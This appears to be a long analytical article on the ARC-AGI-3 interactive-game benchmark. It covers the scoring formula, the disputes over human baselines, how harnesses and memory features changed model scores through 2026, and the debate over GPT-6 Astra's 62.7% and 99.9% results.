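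ARC Prize also thought the two models failed differently. Opus 4.7 settled early on a theory and acted on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including the right one, but didn't commit to it. In the game ar25, it identified the mirror effect but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

These examples are specific, and anyone can replay the games, so the patterns are probably real. It is less clear how common they are, because ARC Prize called the first one dominant without giving counts. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize ran it again in a separate mode that prompted it to describe its thinking, which may have changed its behavior. The study also doesn't compare the models with people who failed. In cd82, two of the 11 players stopped after the second level, and it would be useful to know whether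 they made the same mistakes.

The games that models misread are the most informative for the debate about scaling. The recordings show models falling back on their training data move by move, as skeptics would expect, but also observing, forming hypotheses and sometimes finding the correct rule. This fits the claim that models often formed reasonable hypotheses but didn't test and revise them well enough to win, which is weaker than the claim that they can't adapt at all.

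### What people concluded from the launch

ARC Prize took the gap between people and AI as proof that AGI had not arrived. Its post on human performance said, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." In his interview, Kamradt called it a falsifiable claim that there is no AGI because people can do these problems and AI can't. The claim depends on Chollet's criterion that AGI has arrived when nobody can find tasks that people can do and AI can't. Kamradt endorsed that criterion in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*.

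Press headlines were blunter. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) included a graphic in which models failed with scores under 1% and humans passed at 100%. Shortly before the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and the physicist who coined the term "AGI" had both said that AGI was already here. Semafor suggested that the test could be a useful warning signal because of such claims.

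The two sides may agree about what the models can do. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires learning as efficiently as a human, and by that definition the scores are strong evidence against Huang's claim that AGI has arrived. Someone who uses the term to mean a system with broad knowledge and many useful skills can accept every score in the table and still agree with him.

Lukas Donkers, the first game developer ARC Prize hired for the project, told Push to Talk that solving ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, but that there was no AGI as long as it remained unsolved. Marcus makes the same distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions. Donkers also said he didn't believe that scale is all AI needs, a common view among skeptics that he stressed was his personal opinion. He argued that models trained on huge amounts of data learn to repeat and recombine it, and so cannot learn a truly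 new game as they play. He expected only a new kind of system to succeed.

Kamradt instead said the scores were low because companies had trained the current models very heavily for programming, so they did badly outside it. If that is the main reason, a company could raise the scores by training models on many kinds of interactive tasks, without building a new kind of system. The launch scores can't distinguish his explanation from Donkers's, since both predict that models without such training will fail.

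A newsletter item reposted by Stephen's Lighthouse (2026) sided with Donkers. It cited Saining Xie, a professor at New York University, who called language models "anti-Bitter Lesson," a reference to Sutton's bitter lesson, because they depend entirely on knowledge that people have produced and don't learn from raw experience. This criticism applies better to ARC-AGI-3 than to the grid puzzles, because ARC-AGI-3 players have to gather the experience themselves. But it concerns how models learn in training, and a low score on an unfamiliar game is only indirect evidence about that. Marcus and Mitchell appear to have published nothing about the launch.

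### Lisan al Gaib's objections and Chollet's replies

The most detailed criticism of the scoring came from the X account Lisan al Gaib. Its main complaint was that the human 100% and the model's 1% measure different things. The number of moves taken affects the models' RHAE but not the human 100%. The news site The Decoder made the same point in its launch report, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

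To show how large the effect might be, the account estimated what an ordinary person would score. It assumed that the median person solves about 60% of the puzzles and takes 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline. The score is then

0.6 × (1 / 1.5)² = 0.6 × 0.444 = 26.7%

A weaker player who solves 30% and takes three times as many actions as the baseline gets 0.3 × (1/3)², or about 3%.

Both assumptions are guesses, as the account admitted. The 60% came from a statement that about six in ten people solve a typical level, which isn't the same as the share of levels that one person solves. The score also depends on which levels the person finishes. Someone who finishes 60% of the games and makes no progress in the others does score 27%, but someone who finishes the first three of five levels in every game scores only 18%, because those levels carry 40% of the weight. Partial progress in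 unfinished games would raise the 27%. Still, the account was right on its main point, that an average person would have scored far below 100% on the scale ARC Prize used for models.

Lisan al Gaib also objected to the baseline. At the launch, ARC Prize compared models with the second-best of about ten people on each level, all of whom had signed up to solve puzzles. An AI as good as an ordinary person would therefore have scored well below 100%. Chollet answered in an online discussion that the testers were regular people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, and that most readers of the discussion would do better than the baseline. He added that even the best first attempt took many more moves than necessary. This shows that people could reach the baseline, but not that it was typical, because the second-best of any ten people is better than most of them.

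Chollet defended the squared formula, saying that it discounts brute force and that robotics researchers had long used a similar measure, success weighted by path length. That measure doesn't square the ratio, however. ARC Prize said it squared the ratio because a plain one would give half marks to an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person, which it thought too generous. That is a judgement about how to grade, and critics can reasonably disagree with it.

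The cut-off at five times the human number of actions matters less. Chollet said it made practically no difference to the scores, and the formula supports this, since a level finished after the cut-off would earn less than 4%. Lisan al Gaib also suspected that ARC Prize gave later levels more weight so that it could claim credit for detecting a coming breakthrough in learning from experience, but detecting such a breakthrough would be a strength of the test.

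The remaining objection was that the models had only a bare prompt and no harness. According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that the G in AGI stands for general, and that if ordinary people can handle an unfamiliar task without instructions or tools, an AGI shouldn't need prompts and software written for that task. In his view, either AGI is possible and will eventually solve these games alone, or AI will always be a tool that needs a person's help with each new task. He left out a third possibility, that today's models need a harness and later ones may not, or may build their own.

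Kamradt explained that ARC Prize counts whatever a company runs behind its public service as part of the model, since the company offers it for all kinds of work. Whatever a person adds in front of it, such as a clever prompt for these games, counts as human intelligence. Oddly, this makes a code interpreter part of the model if the company runs it but outside help if ARC Prize supplies it. Still, the rule is the same for every company, and it is hard to think of another that ARC Prize could enforce without seeing inside the companies' systems.

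Other critics complained that people saw pictures while the models had to work from arrays of numbers. Chollet joked that, for a fair test, robots should come to the testing centre and use a keyboard and screen like everyone else. The paper gives a better answer with a result from Opus 4.6, which went from 0% to 97.1% on one game through the same interface when given a harness made for some of the public games. The model could evidently make sense of the data, although the harness also let it run code on the frames, which the official set-up did not.

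Kamradt estimated that the response had been about 60% favourable and 40% negative, and said the critics rarely included serious people. This was too dismissive of the critics, because the criticism of the 100% figure was correct and ARC Prize soon changed the baseline.

### The April revision

On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the baseline on each level from the second-best human result to the median and raised the maximum an agent could score on a level from 100% to 115% (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). ARC Prize explained that in at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could lock a player out of the shortest route, so the second-best result depended partly on luck. It had also noticed that someone could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100% overall.

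The higher cap solves that second problem. If an agent comfortably beats the baseline on every level of a six-level game except the third, where it needs twice as many actions as the baseline, it scores 89% under the old rule. Under the new rule, the other five levels earn 115% each, which raises the total to 102%, and ARC Prize counts that as 100%.

The new baseline largely resolves the objection about the second-best player, but on the hardest levels it still comes from a small group of successful players. It is the median among only the people who finished the level. If the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two. With ten finishers, the baseline moves from second place to sixth, but with two or three it stays at second place. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the last level, which carries the most weight.

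ARC Prize put the net effect at about half a point for both humans and AI. That was a large relative change for the models, doubling Opus 4.6's score. For people, half a point is hard to reconcile with Lisan al Gaib's assumptions. Someone who finishes 60% of the games with exactly as many actions as the median finisher would score 60% under the new rule, but 27% under the old one if the second-best player was 1.5 times as efficient. Either the second-best and median players were much closer than that, or the half point doesn't describe the average tester. ARC Prize didn't give an average human RHAE, which would have settled the question.

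Despite the other objections, ARC Prize kept the squared ratio, the weights, the cut-off and the bare prompt, and it continued to show the human score of 100% next to the models' scores. But it released recordings of people playing the public games so that others could work out a fairer comparison. It also now describes an AI score of 100% as matching or beating the median baseline on every level, a clearer target than it gave at launch.

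After reading the revised paper, the forum user momom2 argued in *momom2's Shortform* that "100% human-solvable, <1% AI solved" amounts to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the result one wants. In momom2's view, the squared ratio and the heavy final levels penalize anything below human performance so severely that the score is only informative near the human level. That is a fair description of the scale. If a model halves the number of actions it needs, its credit quadruples, so progress at the bottom hardly shows. But the charge of p-hacking goes too far, because ARC Prize had announced in August 2025, seven months before the launch, that it would compare agents with people by counting actions. The charge would also be serious only if the gap disappeared under another reasonable scoring method.

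### How much of the gap was real

A fair comparison needs the score of an average person. If a program picked one of the human testers at random for each game and repeated that person's moves, its RHAE would be the average human score. The public data allow a rough estimate of that score, because ARC Prize lists how far each of the ten players got in five of the games. In those 50 plays, players finished the game 28 times and failed to finish a single level seven times. The average player completed 67% of the levels by weight.

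This is an upper bound because it ignores how many actions the players took. If the faster half of those who finished a level got full credit and the slower half got half credit, the average would be about 50%. momom2 estimated 40–80% from ARC Prize's graphs, with help from Claude. Both estimates may be too high for the hidden games, because those games are harder and because people finished these five games more often than the public games as a whole. But people can't have done very badly on the hidden games, because at least two of about ten testers had to finish each one.

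If the cut-off means that every finished level earns at least 4%, a model that scores 0.43% can have completed at most 11% of the levels by weight. It would have completed that many only if it had used nearly five times as many actions as a person on every level it finished.

| Way of counting | People | GPT-5.5, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's headline | 100% | 0.43% |
| RHAE for an average person, rough estimate | about 50% | 0.43% |
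| Levels finished, by weight | 67% | at most 11% |

The comparison is loose because the human estimates come from five public games and GPT-5.5's figures come from the semi-private ones, but the gap remains under every way of counting. The headline roughly doubled the human score, and the squared formula may have made the models look closer to zero than they were. Lisan al Gaib's estimate for an ordinary person is still about 70 times Gemini's launch score, and even the weak player in that example scores eight times as high as Gemini.

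The gap between Opus 4.7 and individual people is smaller on some games. On ka59, one of its better games, the model finished one level. Three of the ten people who tried the game finished no levels and two finished only the first, so Opus 4.7 did at least as well as half of them. On cd82, the model scored zero, while at least eight of the 11 people finished every level.

Under these rules, leading models in the spring of 2026 were far worse than ordinary people at learning an unfamiliar game, and ARC Prize's conclusion about AGI holds under its own definition. The scores don't show how much of the gap came from the models and how much from the set-up, because with a minimal harness the models had to manage a long game with little more than their own notes.

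## Harnesses and the jump to 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in summer 2026

For two months after the launch of ARC-AGI-3, no model scored above 0.5% on the semi-private games. Between 1 June and 24 July 2026, the best score rose from 1.5% to 30.16%, still with ARC Prize's minimal harness. That summer, OpenAI and NVIDIA also gave models harnesses with better memory and got much higher scores on the public games. The spring failures now had a second possible explanation, that the models could learn an unfamiliar game but could not remember what they had learned.

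### Three records in eight weeks

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 June | 1.5% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.78% | 92.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16 July | 0.32% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 11 August | 2.11% | 67.1% |

The scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list, except those for Opus 4.8, which ARC Prize gave in a thread on X. ARC Prize explained in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that it tested Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3's games only at the high setting because it had little time before the release. Success on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles did not reliably predict success on the games, since Sol scored slightly higher than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 but about a quarter as high on ARC-AGI-3.

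In the thread on Opus 4.8, which a Hacker News user reposted as *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize compared the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In the game ar25, Opus 4.8 worked out the mirror rule by the fifth frame and finished the first level in 24 actions, while Opus 4.7 had needed 136 and never stated the rule. However, in its May analysis, ARC Prize had credited Opus 4.7 with seeing the mirrored movement at once. It may have looked at a different run, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about anyone's reading of a model's reasoning. In another game, dc22, Opus 4.8 cleared three levels and then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, cycling through five theories that contradicted one another.

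Sol was the first leading model to finish a whole game in ARC Prize's tests. ARC Prize found that it nearly always worked out the basic mechanics and lost later, when it had to combine them into a long plan. Opus 5 finished five more of the 25 public games, four of them at or above the human level, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 also rewrote a game as algebra and derived equations for its reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen before.

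ARC Prize had changed the test slightly before these results. Its original prompt only hinted that a model could leave itself notes, and the GPT and Gemini models often replied with just the name of an action, such as "ACTION1". From June, ARC Prize explicitly told models in the prompt that their replies would carry forward. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The rise from GPT-5.5's 0.43% to Sol's 7.78% therefore reflects both a better model and a clearer prompt, and nobody has measured the two effects separately.

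### What a model loses between moves

ARC Prize's harness discarded the private reasoning that a model wrote before each move once the model had made it. On the next turn, the model saw the earlier screens, its past actions and any notes it had put in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them.

A model might work out on its tenth move that a key rotates a shape, and plan to press the key three times and then push the shape right. If it replies with only the action, on the eleventh move it can see that the shape has turned once but not why it turned the shape. It then has to work out the plan again, and may arrive at a different one.

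The harness also limited the model's history to 175,000 characters. Past that, the oldest messages dropped out, along with any notes they contained. A 64 × 64 screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold no more than about 42 screens. An efficient agent from NVIDIA needed an average of 265 actions to finish a public game. Halfway through a game of that length, a model under the official harness no longer had the record of how it had passed the first levels, even though later levels build on them. It could keep an early discovery only by repeatedly copying it into new replies.

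This kind of forgetting would make a model return to theories it has already tried, as Opus 4.8 did in dc22. But a model with perfect memory could do the same through bad reasoning, and the two causes can't be distinguished from a replay alone. Doing so requires an experiment that changes the memory and keeps the model the same.

### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI ran that experiment on its own model and published the results on 29 July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders had read ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.5's failures and analyzed Sol's attempts the same way. They replaced ARC Prize's connection to the model with OpenAI's newer programming interface, the Responses API, and switched on two features that OpenAI's own products use.

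| | ARC Prize's harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | Gone after each action | Kept from move to move |
| History that grows too long | Oldest messages dropped | Model continues from a summary |
| Length limit | 175,000 characters | 175,000 tokens |

The two limits are nearly equal because most of the text is grids, where each character is one token. OpenAI calls the first feature retained reasoning and the second compaction.

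Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction turned on, while writing about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported that with its reasoning retained, Sol spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies, and that compaction then raised the score further. RHAE rewards both finishing levels and wasting few moves, so the gain could have come from either. Sol finished all six levels of one game with the new settings, while no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had solved any level of that game beyond the first.

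The model's training was the same in both conditions, so neither greater scale nor practice on similar games can explain the difference. The comparison is therefore the clearest evidence that the official scores understated what a model could do.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome, and it ended its report by recommending its own interface to customers. The games were also public, so anyone could prepare for them. These facts weaken the 38.3% as a measure of how well Sol handles new games, but they matter less for the comparison between the two harnesses, because both ran the same model on the same games.

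OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48%, close to the roughly 50% implied by the published results of five games. By OpenAI's numbers, Sol's score rose from just over a quarter of the average tester's to about four fifths.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. Under the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. If the two settings had raised both scores in the same proportion, Sol would have reached about 22% on the semi-private games, still behind Opus 5. This is a rough calculation, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. In June it said that Opus 4.8 scored higher on the public games, 4.9% against 1.5%, because it had made those games easier. Its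 later testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private games. The June and July scores fit the June statement.

### The Duke harness and the trouble with two games

A harness can instead raise a score by supplying strategies that its programmers worked out. ARC Prize's standard example is a test with researchers at Duke University. On a variant of the public game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness the researchers had built by hand and zero without it. On another game, bp35, it scored zero with or without the harness.

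ARC Prize took the 97.1% as proof that the model could read the screens. It also concluded from bp35 that hand-made strategies do not carry over to a game the harness was not built for. The Decoder reported at the launch that ARC Prize kept such harnesses out of the official test for this reason. The harness contained human work on particular games, so the 97.1% partly reflected that work.

The conclusion about transfer rests on a comparison of two games that differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. Few people finished bp35, while most models make some progress on tr87, according to ARC Prize. Even a perfectly general harness might have failed on bp35 with a model as weak as Opus 4.6. Showing that hand-made strategies don't transfer would require testing the harness on several unfamiliar games of ordinary difficulty.

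### NVIDIA's agent and the public set

In August, NVIDIA reported that its agent AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), running on Claude Opus 5, scored 100% on the public games. NVIDIA had built AVO to write faster code for graphics chips. In one earlier test, it worked for seven days on a piece of code that language models depend on, tried more than 500 approaches and kept 40 versions.

For a job of that length, AVO has two parts that a minimal harness lacks. A memory stores earlier attempts, test results and reasoning so that the agent can continue from where it left off, and a supervisor detects loops and dead ends and redirects the agent to a different approach. NVIDIA connected the same agent to the games and gave it each screen as text and the list of available actions, but no information about the rules or goals. The agent finished all 183 levels in 6,624 actions.

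Unlike the Duke harness, AVO consists mainly of parts that were not made for the games. However, NVIDIA borrowed AVO's way of presenting the games from VISTA, an earlier system for ARC-AGI-3, so some knowledge of the benchmark went into the design. VISTA had finished the same 183 levels with Opus 5 in 7,542 actions by running the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming assistant. Two quite different agents completed every public game with the same model, which suggests that the details of NVIDIA's design mattered less than having a strong model with tools and a memory.

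Another system, Tycho, has the model write a program that imitates the game. RHAE makes this attractive because ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the real game, so a model can try a hundred moves in its own copy without lowering its score. RHAE therefore measures efficiency by how much experience of the game a system needed, not by how much computation it used.

According to NVIDIA's headline, AVO took Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. Further down, its engineers warn against that reading because the two runs used different reasoning settings and different systems, and the 30% comes from the semi-private games. They did not test the memory or the supervisor separately. The 100% comes from the 25 public games, which had been online for months along with recordings of people playing them. It shows that an agent built around Opus 5 could finish those games, but it is much weaker evidence of how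 the agent would do on unseen ones.

| Set-up | What it adds | Model | Games | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | Hand-made strategies | Claude Opus 4.6 | Variant of tr87 | 0% | 97.1% |
| Duke | The same | Claude Opus 4.6 | bp35 | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI's settings | Retained reasoning, summaries | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| AVO | Tools, memory, supervisor | Claude Opus 5 | 25 public | — | 100% |

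Other researchers worked on general memory. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that stores memories, writes its own reusable skills and revises its own prompt. The agent had started two Pokémon games without any tools made for them, and Karten later adapted it to ARC-AGI-3. In such a harness, the model itself adds any knowledge about a game.

### Does memory belong to the model?

ARC Prize has a reasonable case for testing models without help. A single minimal set-up keeps the programmers' intelligence out of the score and lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies. It also allows memory, since a model can write anything in its reply. ARC Prize restated its case in September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, saying that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

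OpenAI replies that it trained its models to keep their reasoning private and have it available later, and that ChatGPT works this way. Taking the reasoning away creates a situation that never occurs in normal use. An advocate of the minimal harness can answer that the test is meant to show how models cope with unusual situations. That answer has some force, but it changes what the test measures. A person who forgot their thoughts after every move and had to rely on a notebook would also do badly at these games, but that wouldn't show they were bad at working out rules.

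ARC Prize's own principles support OpenAI's side here. Its policy is to give people and machines the same test, with no extra information or strategy for either. The people it tested had no notepad or code interpreter, but they could remember their earlier thinking, so retained reasoning gives a model something comparable to what they had, and a code interpreter does not. Kamradt had also counted whatever a company runs behind its public service as part of the model. OpenAI sells retained reasoning and compaction to every customer through such a service, so by that rule the official runs had left out part of Sol.

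Chollet largely accepted this. In his reply to OpenAI, which The Decoder added to its report, he ruled out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He admitted that this creates "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. This rule excludes the Duke harness and allows OpenAI's settings. It is less clear whether he would allow AVO, whose core is general but whose interface was adapted to the games.

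ARC Prize can read the notes a model writes in its replies, but it can't read the private reasoning that OpenAI's service stores, so it has to trust that nothing else is in there. ARC Prize may also have unintentionally given one company an advantage. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether it had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, some of the gap between 7.78% and 30.16% came from the interface. ARC Prize maintained that its official scores use one standard approach without company-specific settings.

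This argument affects the skeptics' inference more than ARC Prize's. Scores below 1% still showed that no model, as tested, could match people. But Lukas Donkers, one of the games' developers, had concluded from such failures that language models cannot learn a truly new game as they play. Sol, with its own reasoning restored, got most of the way to an ordinary person's score on the public games, and Opus 5 reached 30% on the hidden ones without OpenAI's settings. Someone who still agrees with Donkers has to argue that the games were no longer truly new.

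### Better reasoning or more practice

Some evidence supports that argument. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 and its format became public, unlike the models ARC Prize tested at launch. Chollet had predicted in February that scores would rise quickly if companies targeted the test. Anthropic has not explained the gain. The Decoder suggested that the company could have paid people to label good moves and recoveries from mistakes in similar puzzles, then rewarded the model for exploring and correcting itself, but it had no evidence of this.

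Guanghan Ning tested whether the gain carried over to Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games that he made. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with two models that it should have beaten easily if its ARC-AGI-3 result reflected a general leap. One was Anthropic's Fable 5, from a family that ARC Prize put at around 20% on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller than on ARC Prize's games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre.

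ARC Prize credited the gain to stronger logical reasoning, and Kamradt defended that explanation. He said one bad result on an odd game could be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, he noted, despite scoring a twentieth as much overall. He thought only detailed results from many more unfamiliar games could show how broad the gain was. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. He compared this to progress on programming benchmarks, where companies first trained for one popular test and the skill then spread as researchers added harder and stranger cases.

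Both men may be right. Training on one genre of game can teach a model habits that work elsewhere, such as testing a key before forming a theory, even if the model remains much better at that genre. Ning's evidence counts against reading the rise from 1.5% to 30.16% as a twentyfold improvement in learning new games. So does the squared scoring, which exaggerates such ratios.

### Romero's two scandals

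The fullest reading by a skeptic is Alberto Romero's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, published between Sol's result and OpenAI's report. He called Sol's 7.8% "scandalously bad and scandalously good". It was bad because a system that could work on open problems in mathematics lost games he could figure out in a few minutes, and good because Sol had scored nearly 20 times as much as GPT-5.5, released three months earlier. He noted that if this trend continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year.

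Romero overstated the gap when he wrote that people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI estimated that an average tester would score about 48% on the public games, so Sol was several times worse than a person, though not twelve times. But his explanation of the failure has held up well. ARC Prize had found that Sol understood the games and then lost track of its plans. Romero thought this was mostly a memory problem, and that reaching 50% would depend more on better scaffolding around the model than on greater intelligence. Within three weeks OpenAI had reached 38.3% on the public games by changing only how Sol's memory worked.

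Romero nonetheless held that there is "no AGI until ARC-AGI, in all its versions, is saturated", and that even then we might have to wait. He could therefore welcome the progress and still think AGI was far off. He also acknowledged a weakness in his position, asking whether the result would become a footnote once models had better memories, and whether a fourth version of the test would send scores back to zero.

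Some of his readers were less willing to change their minds. One commented that even a score of 100% would be irrelevant, because companies always saturate these tests by building large collections of similar games and training on them. Another doubted that the models' fluid intelligence in daily use matched their ARC scores. The first reader's explanation may be correct, and Ning's results lend it some support, but the reader assumes it will hold for every future score. The explanation also can't account for Sol's gain between two harnesses, since the training was the same in both.

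Marcus, Mitchell and Bouchard do not seem to have commented on the summer scores. Mitchell is now one of three academics on a panel that reviews ARC Prize's methods and testing policy. The panel does not review individual results, so her membership is not evidence of what she thought of a 30% score.

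## GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

On 3 September 2026, six weeks after Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The same day, ARC Prize published two scores for it on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. In the Standard harness, ARC Prize's minimal set-up, Astra scored 62.7% in a run that cost $26,098. In the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the two memory features OpenAI had recommended in July, it scored 99.9% for $18,817. Both scores were records. Within days, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said that AGI had arrived, while critics replied that the software around the model had produced the higher score.

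### Scores by reasoning effort

OpenAI lets customers choose how much its models reason before each reply. ARC Prize tested six settings in both harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
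| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The six runs in the Provider Adapter harness are within 3.2 points of each other. One game is worth 1.8 points, so their order means little. The top score also leaves hardly any room for failure, since missing only the last level of a single six-level game would have lowered Astra's score by at least 0.3 points.

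In the Standard harness, the effort setting mattered far more, and higher effort usually cost less. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) attributes the saving to Astra needing far fewer computing steps at higher effort. The effect is large in these games because the model rereads its history before every move, so a plan with ten fewer moves also avoids ten rereadings.

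The bottom two rows look odd because Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with reasoning set to "none" as it did at the low setting. ARC Prize did not explain this. Perhaps "none" falls back to a default near medium, since the "none" and medium runs had similar scores and costs. But in the Provider Adapter harness, the "none" run scored lowest, as one would expect of the weakest setting, and cost the most. Another possibility is that Astra thinks in its visible reply when it has no private reasoning. The Standard harness carries forward only that reply from the model's own text, so the little private thinking Astra does at the low setting would be lost. This is a guess that could be tested against the recorded replies.

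The 96.7% is harder to explain. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that this run beat maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points, and concludes that "the scaffolding outperformed the reasoning dial outright." But if the setting switches reasoning off, the Provider Adapter harness had no private reasoning to preserve, so preserving it can't have added 61 points. Either Astra still reasons in some form at that setting, or the harness's other feature, which summarizes long histories, produced most of the gain. ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

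### A shorthand for each game

In the Standard harness, ARC Prize can read the notes a model writes for itself. ARC Prize thought Astra's notes were more precise and dense than those of earlier models, and they included a shorthand that Astra made up as it played. The examples below come from two games. The numbers 8, 9, 10 and 14 stand for colours, and the pairs in brackets are positions on the screen.

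| Game | Astra's note | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| s5i5 | `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | The level, how far a part has rotated, and the lengths of the mechanisms |
| s5i5 | `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | Three changes to make, in order |
| s5i5 | `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Where to find the control for each operation |
| wa30 | `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | The turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything, and the direction |

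The last note is 37 characters long, while the screen it refers to takes at least 4,096. It takes few tokens to copy such short notes forward before the Standard harness drops the oldest messages. The notes also contain the plan, which earlier models worked out in private and then lost.

The shorthand may explain why Astra depended less on OpenAI's memory features than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, Sol scored about a third as much without the features as with them. On the semi-private games, Astra at maximum effort scored nearly two thirds as much without them, although that ratio makes Astra look less dependent than it was because its score with them had reached the ceiling.

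Other people had already built this habit into software. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists outside systems with self-reported results. One of them, Retrodict, makes the model check each theory about a game against everything recorded so far before making another move. Another, Tycho, is built around a program that imitates the game, and its makers reported in July that it scored 100% on the public games for $2,986. Two of its makers, Sahar Vahdati and Andrei Aioanei, also wrote the survey that described a fundamental limit in how AI systems combine several steps. Astra kept a compact model of the game in its notes without software of that kind.

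ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a third harness that let the model write and run code. Astra built new tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added programs for combat, for predicting the patrols, and for checking its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter.

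### Half as many moves as people

With maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

ARC Prize calls that baseline "the median tested human" in its summary, but the baseline leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time, so the comparison was harder than that phrase suggests.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to remain less efficient than people, since even a system able to win a game might need much more exploration. In September it reported that brute-force methods still did, but that the leading models showed a nearly all-or-nothing pattern. Once they understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

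The score doesn't show how far ahead of the human baseline Astra was. An agent reaches the 115% cap on a level by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and further savings add nothing to its score. A later model that used a tenth of the human actions could therefore hardly score higher than Astra.

The 51.7% may not mean that Astra learns twice as well as people. ARC Prize gave its testers limited time and $5 for each game they finished, so trying a key was often quicker than stopping to think. Astra could think for as long as its setting allowed. The action count also doesn't include whatever Astra had practised beforehand, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would take into account.

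ARC Prize paid human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 a game, roughly 27 times as much. ARC Prize suggested that the energy a brain uses might be a closer comparison and priced it at 0.067 cents a game, which would make Astra about half a million times as expensive. That comparison is not like-for-like either, because OpenAI's prices also cover chips, buildings and staff.

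### How 99.9% came to stand beside 7.8%

The results table in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. The Sol and Opus 5 scores came from the Standard harness. According to a footnote, Astra ran in a harness with two changed settings, which OpenAI said matched real-world performance better and did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The table therefore compared a new model that had its memory features with older models that did not.

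The Hacker News user intenex called the scorecard "extremely misleading", despite thinking Astra was probably AGI. In the passage intenex quoted, OpenAI estimated that Sol would score around 30% with the same harness. The user suggested that using this figure would have obliged OpenAI to give Opus 5 similar credit. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by printing 62.7%, which was already twice the previous record.

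Many reports compared 99.9% with 7.8%. TNW did so in its launch coverage, and its follow-up on the AGI claim described human parity on the same basis. It later disclosed this to readers and said the fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%.

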